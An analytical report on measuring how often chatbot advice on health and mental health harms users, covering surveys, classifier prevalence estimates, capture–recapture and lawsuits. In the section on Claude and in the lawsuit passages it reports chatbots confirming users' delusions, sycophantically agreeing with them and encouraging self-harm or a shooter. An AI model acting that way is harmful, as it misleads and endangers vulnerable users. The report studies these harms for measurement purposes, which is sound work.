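Surveys can fill in some of what company data leave out, because they count people rather than accounts and can ask about every chatbot at once. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* cites OpenAI's study for the finding that 30% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT weekly by mid-2025. The share who ask for advice depends on the subject:

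| Group | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, December 2025 | Ever used a chatbot for health information | 32% |
| US adults aged 18–49, October 2025 | Used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly | 35% |
| US teenagers, April–May 2025 | Regularly used AI companions | 52% |
| US teenagers, April–May 2025 | Used AI companions specifically for emotional support | 12% |
| Americans, 2025 | Ever used a chatbot for information or practical advice | 60% |

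The first four rows come from surveys that Mengesha and colleagues cite. The share in the first row had doubled in a year. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) cites the survey behind the last row, which groups legal and financial advice with schoolwork, careers and product recommendations. The 60% figure can't be used as a denominator for harm from bad legal advice because it includes people who only wanted help with something else, such as choosing a product.

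The second row is higher than the first, although weekly use for mental health should be rarer than any use for health. The younger age range explains part of the difference. The wording may explain more, because "AI tools" includes more than chatbots and respondents decide what counts as support.

The 35% is a share of people, so it could be roughly right even though only 1.9% of messages in OpenAI's study were about relationships and personal reflection. The average user sent about 26 messages a week. If 35% of users each sent just one message about their feelings that week, those messages would make up only 1.3% of the total. The two figures describe different populations, but they could both be roughly right, because a small share of messages can come from a large share of users.

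### Heavy users and people who are already ill

An average rate can be far from the rate for almost every user. Suppose that 1,000 cases occur in a billion person-years, or 0.1 per 100,000, and that 900 of them occur among the 1% of users who talk to the chatbot most. The rate is then 9 per 100,000 among these heavy users and 0.01 among everyone else, so the average is 90 times too low for the first group and 10 times too high for the second. The average can also fall without anyone becoming safer. If another 500 million light users joined, it would fall by 30%.

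*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people visiting a psychotherapy outpatient clinic at a German university hospital between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the 812 patients who answered the main question, 245 (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health at some point. Another 236 didn't answer it.

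Among the 217 users who said how often they had done this in the past three months, 69 chose "once", 41 once a week, 77 several times a week, 16 once a day and 14 several times a day. If "several" means three, the 14 heaviest users would account for 43% of all sessions and the 69 lightest for less than 1%. The mean would be 41 sessions per user and the median 13. Some of those who chose "once" may not have done it at all in those three months, because the question didn't offer "not at all" as an answer.

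The heaviest users were also the most likely to have turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis. Among patients who answered both questions, 38% of one-time users had done so, compared with 70% of weekly users and 85% of daily users. Diel and colleagues let patients decide what counted as a crisis, and there were only 26 daily users, but the differences are large. Two-thirds of the patients who had used a chatbot in a crisis said it hadn't helped. A few people account for much of the use, and probably for even more of the danger, so an analyst shouldn't give every user the same weight. Frequent use could be a result of being very unwell as well as a cause of it.

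This survey doesn't show that patients use chatbots for mental health more than the public does. Its figure of 30.1% is within the range of roughly 25% to 50% that Diel and colleagues cite from surveys of the general public and of chatbot users. The comparison is loose because the surveys differ in their questions and in their respondents' ages.

Differences within the clinic are clearer. The share of patients who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health falls steeply with age:

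| Age | Patients | Had consulted a chatbot about mental health |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 213 | 46% |
| 30–39 | 194 | 37% |
| 40–49 | 144 | 26% |
| 50–59 | 175 | 16% |
| 60 and over | 86 | 10% |

This matters because psychosis most often begins in early adulthood. If use in the population follows a similar pattern, young people who become psychotic are more likely than average to have already been using chatbots, even if the chatbot played no part. Applying the clinic's overall figure of 30% to patients under 30 would understate their exposure by about a third. An analyst who did this would underestimate the number of coincidental cases by the same proportion and wrongly attribute the rest to the chatbot.

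Exposure also varied by diagnosis. About 40% of patients with an anxiety disorder had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, compared with 28% of those without one. Among patients with an eating disorder, the figure was 39%. Diel and colleagues found that the difference for eating disorders disappeared after they adjusted for age, sex, education and other diagnoses, while the difference for anxiety remained. Such adjustments help explain why some patients use chatbots more, but a denominator should use the unadjusted figure because it counts how many patients were exposed, whether or not youth explains the higher rate among those with eating disorders.

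The survey provides little evidence about the harm described in most of the case reports, because only five of its 812 patients had a psychotic disorder. Two of those five had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. A survey at a clinic for people with psychosis could produce a very different figure.

Four of the 100 patients who described their experiences had used a chatbot in connection with an eating disorder, for example to count calories or plan weight loss, and one of them mentioned having bulimia. Most other users who made the same requests would be asking ordinary questions about dieting. An analyst who sorts conversations by topic would probably file them all under fitness, and so leave some of the people at greatest risk out of the denominator for mental health.

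## Counting risky conversations in chat logs

Companies that run chatbots can search their own conversation logs for signs of a crisis instead of waiting for someone to report one. They start with a taxonomy, a detailed guide to what counts as a sign of, for example, psychosis. A classifier, often another language model, applies the guide to many conversations, and people check a sample of its decisions. The company then divides the number of flagged users or messages by the total to calculate the prevalence.

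OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of this kind for October 2025:

| What the classifier looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

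0.15% of 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people. The three groups overlap, so the share of users with at least one of these signs could be from 0.15% to 0.37%.

These figures could serve as denominators for a rate of harm, though they don't measure harm themselves. If we knew how many of the 560,000 users with possible psychosis or mania got worse because of what ChatGPT told them, we could divide that number by 560,000 to get the risk for the people most likely to be harmed.

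The two columns together show roughly how many flagged messages each flagged user sent. The average user sent about 26 messages a week in July 2025. If 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, flagged users sent an average of about four flagged messages a week. People absorbed in a delusion can send hundreds of messages a week. Either most flagged users sent only one or two flagged messages, or the classifier missed many of the messages that the sickest users sent.

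OpenAI warns that the estimates "may change materially" and that small differences in measurement matter a great deal when what is being measured is so rare. It also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. They weren't judging whether users were psychotic, so this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the 0.07% estimate. It also isn't corrected for chance agreement. Kappa, which makes that correction, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if every clinician rated half the replies undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if every clinician rated 80% of them undesirable.

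### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. With p for the true prevalence, the share of users it flags is:

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the true cases it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

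p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI's announcement includes neither number and doesn't make clear whether the published percentages are already corrected. The table is based on the assumptions that they are uncorrected and that the classifier catches 80% of true cases. It uses four invented values for the classifier's specificity.

| Assumed specificity | True prevalence if 0.07% are flagged | People, out of 800 million | Flagged users who are true cases |
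|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.088% | 700,000 | 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.075% | 600,000 | 86% |
| 99.95% | 0.025% | 200,000 | 29% |
| 99.93% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

A classifier that wrongly flags 7 people in 10,000 would produce OpenAI's figure of 0.07% even if no users were psychotic or manic. If that figure isn't corrected for false alarms, the classifier's specificity must be at least about 99.93%, because false alarms can't outnumber the users it flagged. A specificity of 99.9% would mean about 10 false alarms per 10,000 people, which would imply a negative prevalence.

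Sensitivity also affects the estimated prevalence, but changing it can't reduce the estimate to zero. At a specificity of 99.99%, halving the sensitivity from 80% to 40% doubles the estimated prevalence to 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to trade false positives against missed cases. In a footnote, it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

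False alarms inflate the share of users flagged more than the share of messages, because each user sends many messages and any of them could be wrongly flagged. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1 message in 50,000 and one flagged message is enough to count the user. If each user sends 26 messages, false alarms alone would flag about 0.05% of users, or roughly three-quarters of the published 0.07%, but they would make up only a fifth of the flagged messages. Most of the flagged users could therefore be false alarms even if most of the flagged messages were correctly identified.

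A company can check for this with fairly little work. If clinicians read the conversations of 1,000 flagged users chosen at random, they could estimate the share of true cases to within about three percentage points, which is easily enough to tell 86% from 29%. Measuring sensitivity takes much more work because the missed cases are hidden among hundreds of millions of unflagged users. In the 99.99% row, clinicians would have to read the conversations of about 6,700 unflagged users to find one missed case.

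OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes warning signs that emerge only when someone reads several conversations together. A classifier that looks at one conversation at a time would miss people who show only these signs, even if it classified every conversation correctly.

### Why a weekly share can't be multiplied by 52

Suppose that the 0.07% is right and that the same people use ChatGPT all year. If the classifier flags the same users every week, then 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania during the year. If it flags a completely different group each week, the share is 52 × 0.07%, or about 3.6%. With 800 million users, the yearly total could therefore be anywhere from 560,000 to about 29 million people.

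The answer depends on how long people keep showing signs. If each person does so for D weeks in a row and nobody relapses, then a fraction 1/D of the flagged group is new each week:

yearly share = 0.07% + 51 × 0.07% ÷ D

| How long each person shows signs | Share of users flagged in a year |
|---|---|
| All year (the same people throughout) | 0.07% |
| 10 weeks | 0.43% |
| 4 weeks | 0.96% |
| 1 week | 3.64% |

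False alarms make the problem worse. They are more likely than a long illness to fall on different people each week, so a company's count of everyone it has ever flagged becomes less accurate as it grows. In one row above, 0.05% of users are false alarms and 0.02% are true cases that the classifier caught. If the true cases stay the same all year and the false alarms are new people every week, the classifier will have flagged 2.62% of users by the end of the year, and fewer than 1 in 100 of them will be true cases.

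OpenAI could largely solve the first problem by following the same accounts through the year and counting each flagged account once. That would also show how many people were flagged for the first time, which is closer to an incidence. Readers can't calculate either figure from the published weekly shares.

### Later figures from OpenAI

OpenAI's main updates since its October 2025 estimates, February's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and the May announcement about context, give no new figure for the share of users in distress. Multiplying newer user totals by the old percentages would assume that the mix of users hadn't changed.

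Most of the other numbers that OpenAI publishes describe ChatGPT's replies. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable replies in a test about psychosis, mania and isolated delusions rose from 27% in the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 93% in the October version. OpenAI built the test from cases that its models were getting wrong, and the addendum warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The August result therefore doesn't mean that 73% of all replies to psychotic users were unacceptable.

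A later test shows that such scores can differ from results in ordinary use. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on models released that August, the failure rate on simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users. Either the simulated users were unlike the real ones or the online experiment was too small to detect the change. OpenAI says it will investigate the disparity.

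OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that its latest update had cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in actual use. This is closer to what an analyst needs, but it is a relative reduction, which could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The first would leave ten times as many bad replies as the second.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) comes closer to giving an absolute rate. OpenAI took a broadly representative set of recent conversations, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. Automated labeling found that about 0.056% of the new replies might have violated its policy on harassment. OpenAI describes the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased, and it expects the rate in actual use to be lower because other safeguards would block some of the replies. Applying the same method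 to dangerous medical advice would be very useful for estimating harm.

### What Claude told its users

A log study can also look for conversations in which the chatbot's own replies might mislead someone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

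To protect privacy, the researchers used Clio, a tool that has language models read the conversations and shows people only summaries of groups of similar ones. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A distortion of reality counted as severe if Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. The researchers also rated several factors that might make harm more likely, including how vulnerable the user seemed.

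The last column of the table divides the number of conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined in more detail by 1.5 million, so it is approximate.

| What Claude Opus 4.5 rated | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.5% |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 0.01–0.1% | 0.5% |
| Potential to distort actions | 0.01–0.1% | 0.9% |
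| Vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% | 2.1% |

Distorted beliefs are the most common problem among severe cases, but distorted actions are the most common once moderate cases are included. The cases of distorted actions include conversations in which Claude wrote someone's romantic messages word for word. In conversations involving distorted beliefs, Claude more often agreed with something the user already believed than made something up. It told some users that they were right about being under surveillance, or that they were prophets. Users usually asked for this kind of confirmation and then built on it.

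Rates also vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness. The figure for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, was under 1%. A chatbot used less for programming would probably have a higher overall rate even if it gave identical answers. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ between companies for this reason and because their models behave differently.

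The 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things, although the figures are close. OpenAI counted users whose messages suggested illness, whatever ChatGPT replied, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies were the problem, whether or not the user was ill. A rate per conversation also differs from a rate per user. If each user has five conversations a week and each conversation has a 0.076% chance of being severe, about 0.38% of users will have at least one severe conversation that week. The share would be lower if a few people had most of the severe conversations.

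With 1.5 million conversations, chance alone would move the 0.076% rate by only about 0.004 percentage points in either direction, but classifier mistakes could move it much further. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe), because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would pass whenever fewer than 5% of the test conversations were severe. The first screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating, which would make the published rates slightly too low.

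The ratings measure potential, so a conversation can be rated severe even if the user closed the app and forgot about it. The researchers also looked for signs that the conversations had affected users. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had done something they seemed to regret, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted.

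Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a probable lower bound, because the study treated each conversation separately and most people who regret following advice won't go back and tell the chatbot. Missed cases do lower the figures, but false alarms raise them. The 0.018% amounts to about 270 conversations. If the classifier had checked about 13,000 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort actions and wrongly found regret in 1% of them, those errors would account for 130 of the 270.

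### The rise in the Claude data

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so this result comes instead from more than 500,000 interactions that users chose to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

Some of the increase occurred because personal topics became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase took several months, and a new model alone should have produced a more sudden jump. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

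Another possibility is that people rated fewer conversations of other kinds. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 rated conversations are risky and most of the rest are complaints about Claude getting something wrong. If a better model cuts the other 960 to 480, the risky share rises from 4% to 7.7%, even though the number of risky conversations stays the same. The researchers mention this explanation but don't settle on any one cause.

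Users gave a thumbs up to risky conversations more often than to conversations in general. This was also true of conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not of those in which they had acted and regretted it. Relying on complaints can miss harm, because people who still believe what the chatbot told them have no reason to report it.

### From unsafe answers to injuries

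An analyst can also estimate harm without counting any cases, by following advice from the chatbot to the injury:

injuries = pieces of advice × share that is unsafe × chance that the user acts on it × chance that acting on it causes injury

This method, like counting the recommendations people followed, works much better for advice with a quick physical effect, such as a wrong dose or a reason to ignore chest pain, than for a slowly growing delusion.

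The natural way to measure the unsafe share would be to have clinicians grade a representative sample of answers. In a similar 2025 review of mental health conversations, psychiatrists and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 replies and found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, according to OpenAI. But the conversations were deliberately difficult, and the result is again a relative reduction, not the share of all answers that are unsafe.

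Newer health results are also hard to convert into a share of unsafe answers. On HealthBench, a test of health answers scored from 0 to 100, the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol got 55.0, up from 51.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The test awards points for meeting a list of criteria, and an answer can lose points by leaving out something useful, so a score of 55.0 doesn't mean that 45% of the answers are unsafe. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. If dangerous mistakes fell by the same proportion, an unsafe share of 1% on the older model would have been about 0.4% on the newer one. An estimate should therefore name the model that gave the answers.

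There is even less evidence on whether people act on the advice. In the Claude study, about 2% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort actions contained signs that the user had acted and regretted it. The share of users who acted must be higher, since it also includes those who were satisfied and those who never mentioned the outcome.

The calculation below is therefore only an illustration. It starts from the earlier estimate, itself based on assumptions, that ChatGPT gives health advice in 103 million conversations a week, and it uses invented values for all three links.

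| Link | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that is unsafe | 0.33% | 1% | 3% |
| Users who act on unsafe advice | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Those users who are injured | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Injuries per week** | **3** | **206** | **12,360** |

The high estimate is 3,600 times the low one, although none of the three ranges looks absurd by itself. It is unlikely that all three values are at the same extreme, so the full range is too pessimistic. If each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, they combine like this:

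overall factor = exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 10)²)) ≈ 14

The 3, 2 and 10 are the factors by which each link could be above or below its central value. Dividing and multiplying 206 by 14 gives a range of about 15 to 2,900 injuries a week.

Grading answers more accurately would barely narrow the range here. If clinicians established that exactly 1% of the advice was unsafe, the range would still be about 19 to 2,300. Knowing the exact chance of injury, with the other two estimates as uncertain as before, would narrow it to between 56 and 760. Chatbot companies regularly test the quality of answers, but the largest uncertainty in this example is how often people who follow unsafe advice are injured.

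The formula also estimates how many injuries follow unsafe advice, which differs from how many more injuries occur than would without AI advice. Some of those people would have made the same mistake after a web search, and the formula omits the injuries that good advice prevents.

Multiplying averages can give the wrong total even when each average is correct, because the same people may be at high risk at more than one step. Suppose 10% of users are vulnerable, 5.5% of the advice they get is unsafe, and 0.55% of those who act on unsafe advice are injured. For everyone else, the last two figures are 0.5% and 0.05%. In both groups, 20% of people act on unsafe advice. The averages across all users are still 1%, 20% and 0.1%, and multiplying them gives 206 injuries a week. The true total would be about 670, and vulnerable users would suffer 93% of them.

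The Claude study suggests that risks cluster in this way. Conversations with more vulnerable users had more potential for distortion. Among conversations with that potential, those with more vulnerable users were also more likely to contain signs that it had an effect. To avoid the error, a researcher would have to measure the chance of injury among people who received unsafe advice and followed it, but chat logs rarely show what happened to them.

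## Estimating the cases nobody reported

Most of what analysts know about injuries from AI advice comes from people who chose to report them. To estimate the total number of injuries from those reports, analysts need to know the reporting fraction, q.

### From the harm to the database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that must happen before a harm appears in a public incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that an AI contributed to it, keep a record, and tell somebody who will make it public. Editors or software then have to find the account and decide that it fits the database's definition of an incident.

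Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026 after talking to ChatGPT about philosophy and death. His family had never worried about the chatbot, and they went three months without information while the police examined his devices. His father then found American lawyers, and the family is now suing OpenAI. If Mathias had deleted his conversations, or his father hadn't found lawyers abroad, the death would probably have been recorded as a suicide with no mention of ChatGPT.

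The table below uses invented probabilities for two kinds of harm: a teenager's suicide after encouragement from a chatbot, and a late cancer diagnosis after a chatbot said a symptom was harmless. Each percentage applies only to cases that got through the steps above it.

| Step | Harms often lost here | Suicide | Late diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | Slow or invisible ones | 100% | 30% |
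| Someone suspects the AI | Those with other plausible causes | 30% | 5% |
| A record survives | Those in deleted chats or locked accounts | 60% | 50% |
| Someone makes it public | Embarrassing or minor ones | 30% | 2% |
| A database picks it up | Those in countries and languages with little coverage | 50% | 20% |
| It fits the definition | Gradual ones with no single event | 90% | 80% |
| **Reporting fraction, q** | | **2.4%** | **0.0024%** |

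One suicide entry in the database would represent about 41 suicides, while one late-diagnosis entry would represent about 42,000 late diagnoses. The proportions of different harms in a database are therefore a poor guide to their actual proportions.

Late diagnoses are least likely to get past the second and fourth steps. A patient who learns in June that she has cancer may not remember what a chatbot told her in January, and her doctor has no particular reason to ask. Even if she remembers, she has little to gain from calling a reporter.

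The result is also very sensitive to the guesses. If families were twice as likely to suspect the chatbot and twice as likely to go public, q for the suicides would rise from 2.4% to almost 10%.

Incident databases cover some companies more fully than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose to investors, warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Disclosing more failures can also make a company look worse. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogs failures of AI agents, notes that vendors with mature disclosure programs are more visible in its data, and that more of its sources come from one research site than from any other. Its counts therefore can't show which vendor is riskier or how common failures are.

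### Why drug safety's multiplier doesn't carry over

Researchers can measure q by searching intensively for cases in a population and checking how many of them reached the reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that allow this comparison for drug side effects. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

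If 94% of reactions go unreported, an analyst has to multiply the number of reports by about 17 to get the number of reactions. At 82% the multiplier is 5.6, and at 98% it is 50. Even these multipliers may be too low, because the percentages leave out reactions that the intensive search also missed.

Doctors don't reliably report severe reactions more often than milder ones. In general practice, the median unreported share was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites two studies of severe skin reactions with very different reporting rates. In Canada, only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition, reached the national reporting program. At one Australian center, staff had reported the reactions of 71.6% of 81 patients.

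Reporting also varies widely within one group of drugs. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compares the number of reports with the number expected from known side-effect rates and drug use. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from roughly 0.01% to 44%, depending on the drug and the side effect. For biological drugs the highest figure was over 100%, so either the expected number was too low or the reports included duplicates and events the drug didn't cause.

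The next table applies several of these fractions to the nearly 50 mental health crises that reporters for The New York Times found among ChatGPT users.

| Where the reporting fraction comes from | Share reported | Implied number of crises |
|---|---|---|
| One Australian center, severe skin reactions | 71.6% | 70 |
| Statins, highest | 44% | 110 |
| Hazell and Shakir, upper quartile | 18% | 280 |
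| Hazell and Shakir, median | 6% | 830 |
| Hazell and Shakir, lower quartile | 2% | 2,500 |
| Statins, lowest | 0.01% | 500,000 |

None of these fractions is a good estimate for chatbots. A patient's records usually list the drugs she takes, the drug's label lists its known side effects, and the manufacturer has to pass on any reports it receives. A doctor treating someone for psychosis may never learn that the patient used a chatbot, and has no label to consult, so q is probably lower for most harm from AI advice. But the Times was looking for dramatic stories and had millions of readers who might supply them, so its q for the most shocking cases could be higher than that for a typical drug.

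### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

An analyst who can't search systematically for every case, for example in patient records, can compare two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many in the next catch have marks.

Suppose one list has 60 cases and another has 40, and 12 cases are on both. The first list contains 12 of the second list's 40 cases, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all cases, there must be 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200 of them. In general, with n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the lists and m for the number of cases on both:

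N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

The two lists together name 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different people, so an estimated 112 cases are on neither. This formula tends to run high when the overlap is small, and it fails completely if there is none. Chapman's version corrects for this:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

It gives about 191 for the same lists. The usual variance formula gives a 95% range of about 117 to 265, which accounts only for chance.

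The method works only if both lists cover the same place, period and kind of harm, the analyst can tell when two entries describe the same person, and being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Public incident databases probably fail the last condition badly. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources, mostly news articles.

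Suppose there are 1,000 cases and only 100 of them reach the news. One database finds 60 of those 100, and another independently finds 40. On average they will have 24 cases in common, and the formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100, which is the correct number of cases in the news. The other 900 had no chance of getting onto either list, so the overlap can't be used to estimate how many of them there are.

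If the lists were independent samples of all 1,000 cases, they would share 2.4 cases on average. They actually share ten times as many, so the estimate is a tenth of the true number.

Other problems push the estimate up. If the analyst fails to recognize 3 of the 12 shared cases in the first example, perhaps because one list is anonymous, the estimate rises from 200 to 267. Differences in scope between the lists also raise it. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents in May 2024, while the AIAAIC repository held 905 entries, which include "controversies" as well as incidents. A controversy without a harm or near harm doesn't belong in the AI Incident Database, so it enlarges one list without adding to the overlap.

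When two lists are small, the estimated total depends heavily on how many cases they share. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases in the AI Incident Database of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts connected with chatbot conversations in the United States. The OECD's monitor had three. If all three were among the six, Chapman's formula would give a total of 6. The total would be 13 if the lists shared one case and 27 if they shared none.

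By contrast, the same researchers estimate from OpenAI's statistics that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million American conversations that year. That estimate is very rough, partly because it applies failure rates from deliberately difficult test conversations to ordinary ones. Most of the conversations also presumably injured nobody. But however much or little the two lists overlapped, they could not have produced an estimated total above 27.

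Two lists work better together if their cases were collected in different ways. A support group's accounts and a hospital's records would be less likely to miss the same cases than two collections of news stories, but both would still miss some people, such as those who never seek help.

A third list helps further because it lets an analyst estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other. Each case then has one of eight patterns (on all three lists, on the first two only, and so on), and the analyst can count the cases in seven of them, but not those on no list. Those seven counts aren't enough to test whether all three lists tend to miss the same cases, so the analyst has to make an assumption about that.

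*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems in this way to estimate how many incidents went unrecorded and how many people died in them. AI incident databases would also need to distinguish the number of entries from the number of people harmed.

Researchers have begun to apply capture–recapture to AI. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions. All of its data is synthetic, so it tests the method and does not estimate real harm. Mengesha and colleagues used both incident databases, but they treated the counts only as lower bounds and based their own estimate on company statistics.

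Even a perfect capture–recapture estimate would not establish that chatbots caused the illnesses. If both lists contain people who would have fallen ill without a chatbot, the estimated total will include such people too.

### How publicity creates reports

The reporting fraction can also change during the study period. In drug safety, stimulated reporting means a rise in reports that follows a public warning. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) note in *Stimulated Reporting* that the term can also cover clusters of reports prompted by support groups or lawsuits. Chatbots have been the subject of public warnings, support groups and lawsuits.

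Publicity can cause a large spike in reports because it brings in old cases as well as new ones. Suppose AI advice harms 1,000 people every month and 0.5% of them report it, which gives 5 reports a month. A famous lawsuit then raises the reporting fraction to 1% and also prompts 0.2% of the people harmed in the previous two years to come forward. The next month brings 10 reports of new cases and 48 of old ones. Reports have risen almost twelvefold, although the advice is as dangerous as before.

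Sorting the reports by date of harm would remove the spike but not the whole increase. Months before the lawsuit would have 7 reports each, and later months would have 10. An analyst could learn more by asking people what prompted them to report and when they first suspected the chatbot.

The evidence from drugs on whether publicity increases reporting is mixed. Hoffman and colleagues list several studies in which reports rose after a warning or news coverage, but most of those looked at one drug or one group of drugs. They examined 100 drugs, and for 43 of them they could compare the change in reports after a real FDA alert with the change after a "sham alert", a date five quarters earlier when there was no alert. In the short term, reports rose by at least 50% after 7 of the real alerts and 7 of the sham ones.

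The sham dates may not be a fair comparison because the year after each one ends just before the real alert, when reports may have been climbing toward the level that prompted the FDA to act. Consistent with this, reports of the specific side effects named in the alerts rose by a median of 59.3% around the sham dates and fell by 4.8% around the real ones. Four of the five researchers worked for a private company, AdverseEvents, Inc.

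Tippett and Chen (2020), in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, analyzed 412,901 reports about 28 groups of drugs over one year. They found no significant link between the number of reports and the volume of television advertising by lawyers looking for clients. News coverage, Google searches and FDA safety actions did correlate with more reports. Because Tippett and Chen used weekly and monthly totals, they could have detected short bursts that a comparison of half-years would miss. But the correlation can't show whether coverage caused the reports, because a dangerous drug may well produce more of both.

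If chatbots are similar, news coverage of a lawsuit probably matters more than the lawyers' advertising, and there have been many lawsuits to cover. Edelson PC (2026), a plaintiffs' law firm, says it filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, on behalf of Adam Raine's parents. In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases into one coordinated proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said that month that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. By December 1 the proceeding had grown to 33 cases, Focal News reports.

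The total rose from 12 suits to 33 in under ten months, but a running total goes up even when the filing rate is steady, and it falls only if courts close cases. If lawyers filed the first 12 suits between August and February and the other 21 between February and December, they filed about two a month in both periods. The actual filings may be less evenly spaced, since a case can join the group long after it is filed. Suits also come after the harm, so those filed in 2026 may concern events in 2025.

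Counting lawsuits of every kind gives a steeper rise because one event can produce many suits, whether or not chatbots cause harm more often. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reports that 30 of the suits came from survivors of a single school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The survivors accuse OpenAI of encouraging the shooter and failing to alert the police. Families of victims had already filed seven suits in April, bringing the total to 37 for one event in which eight people were killed and 27 wounded. The numerator could therefore be 1, 35 or 37, depending on whether the analyst counts events, victims or suits.

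State lawsuits also add records without adding victims in proportion. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October. The states coordinated and shared lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. An analyst should treat all these complaints as leads and count each person they describe only once.

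### What happened when researchers checked the news against official records

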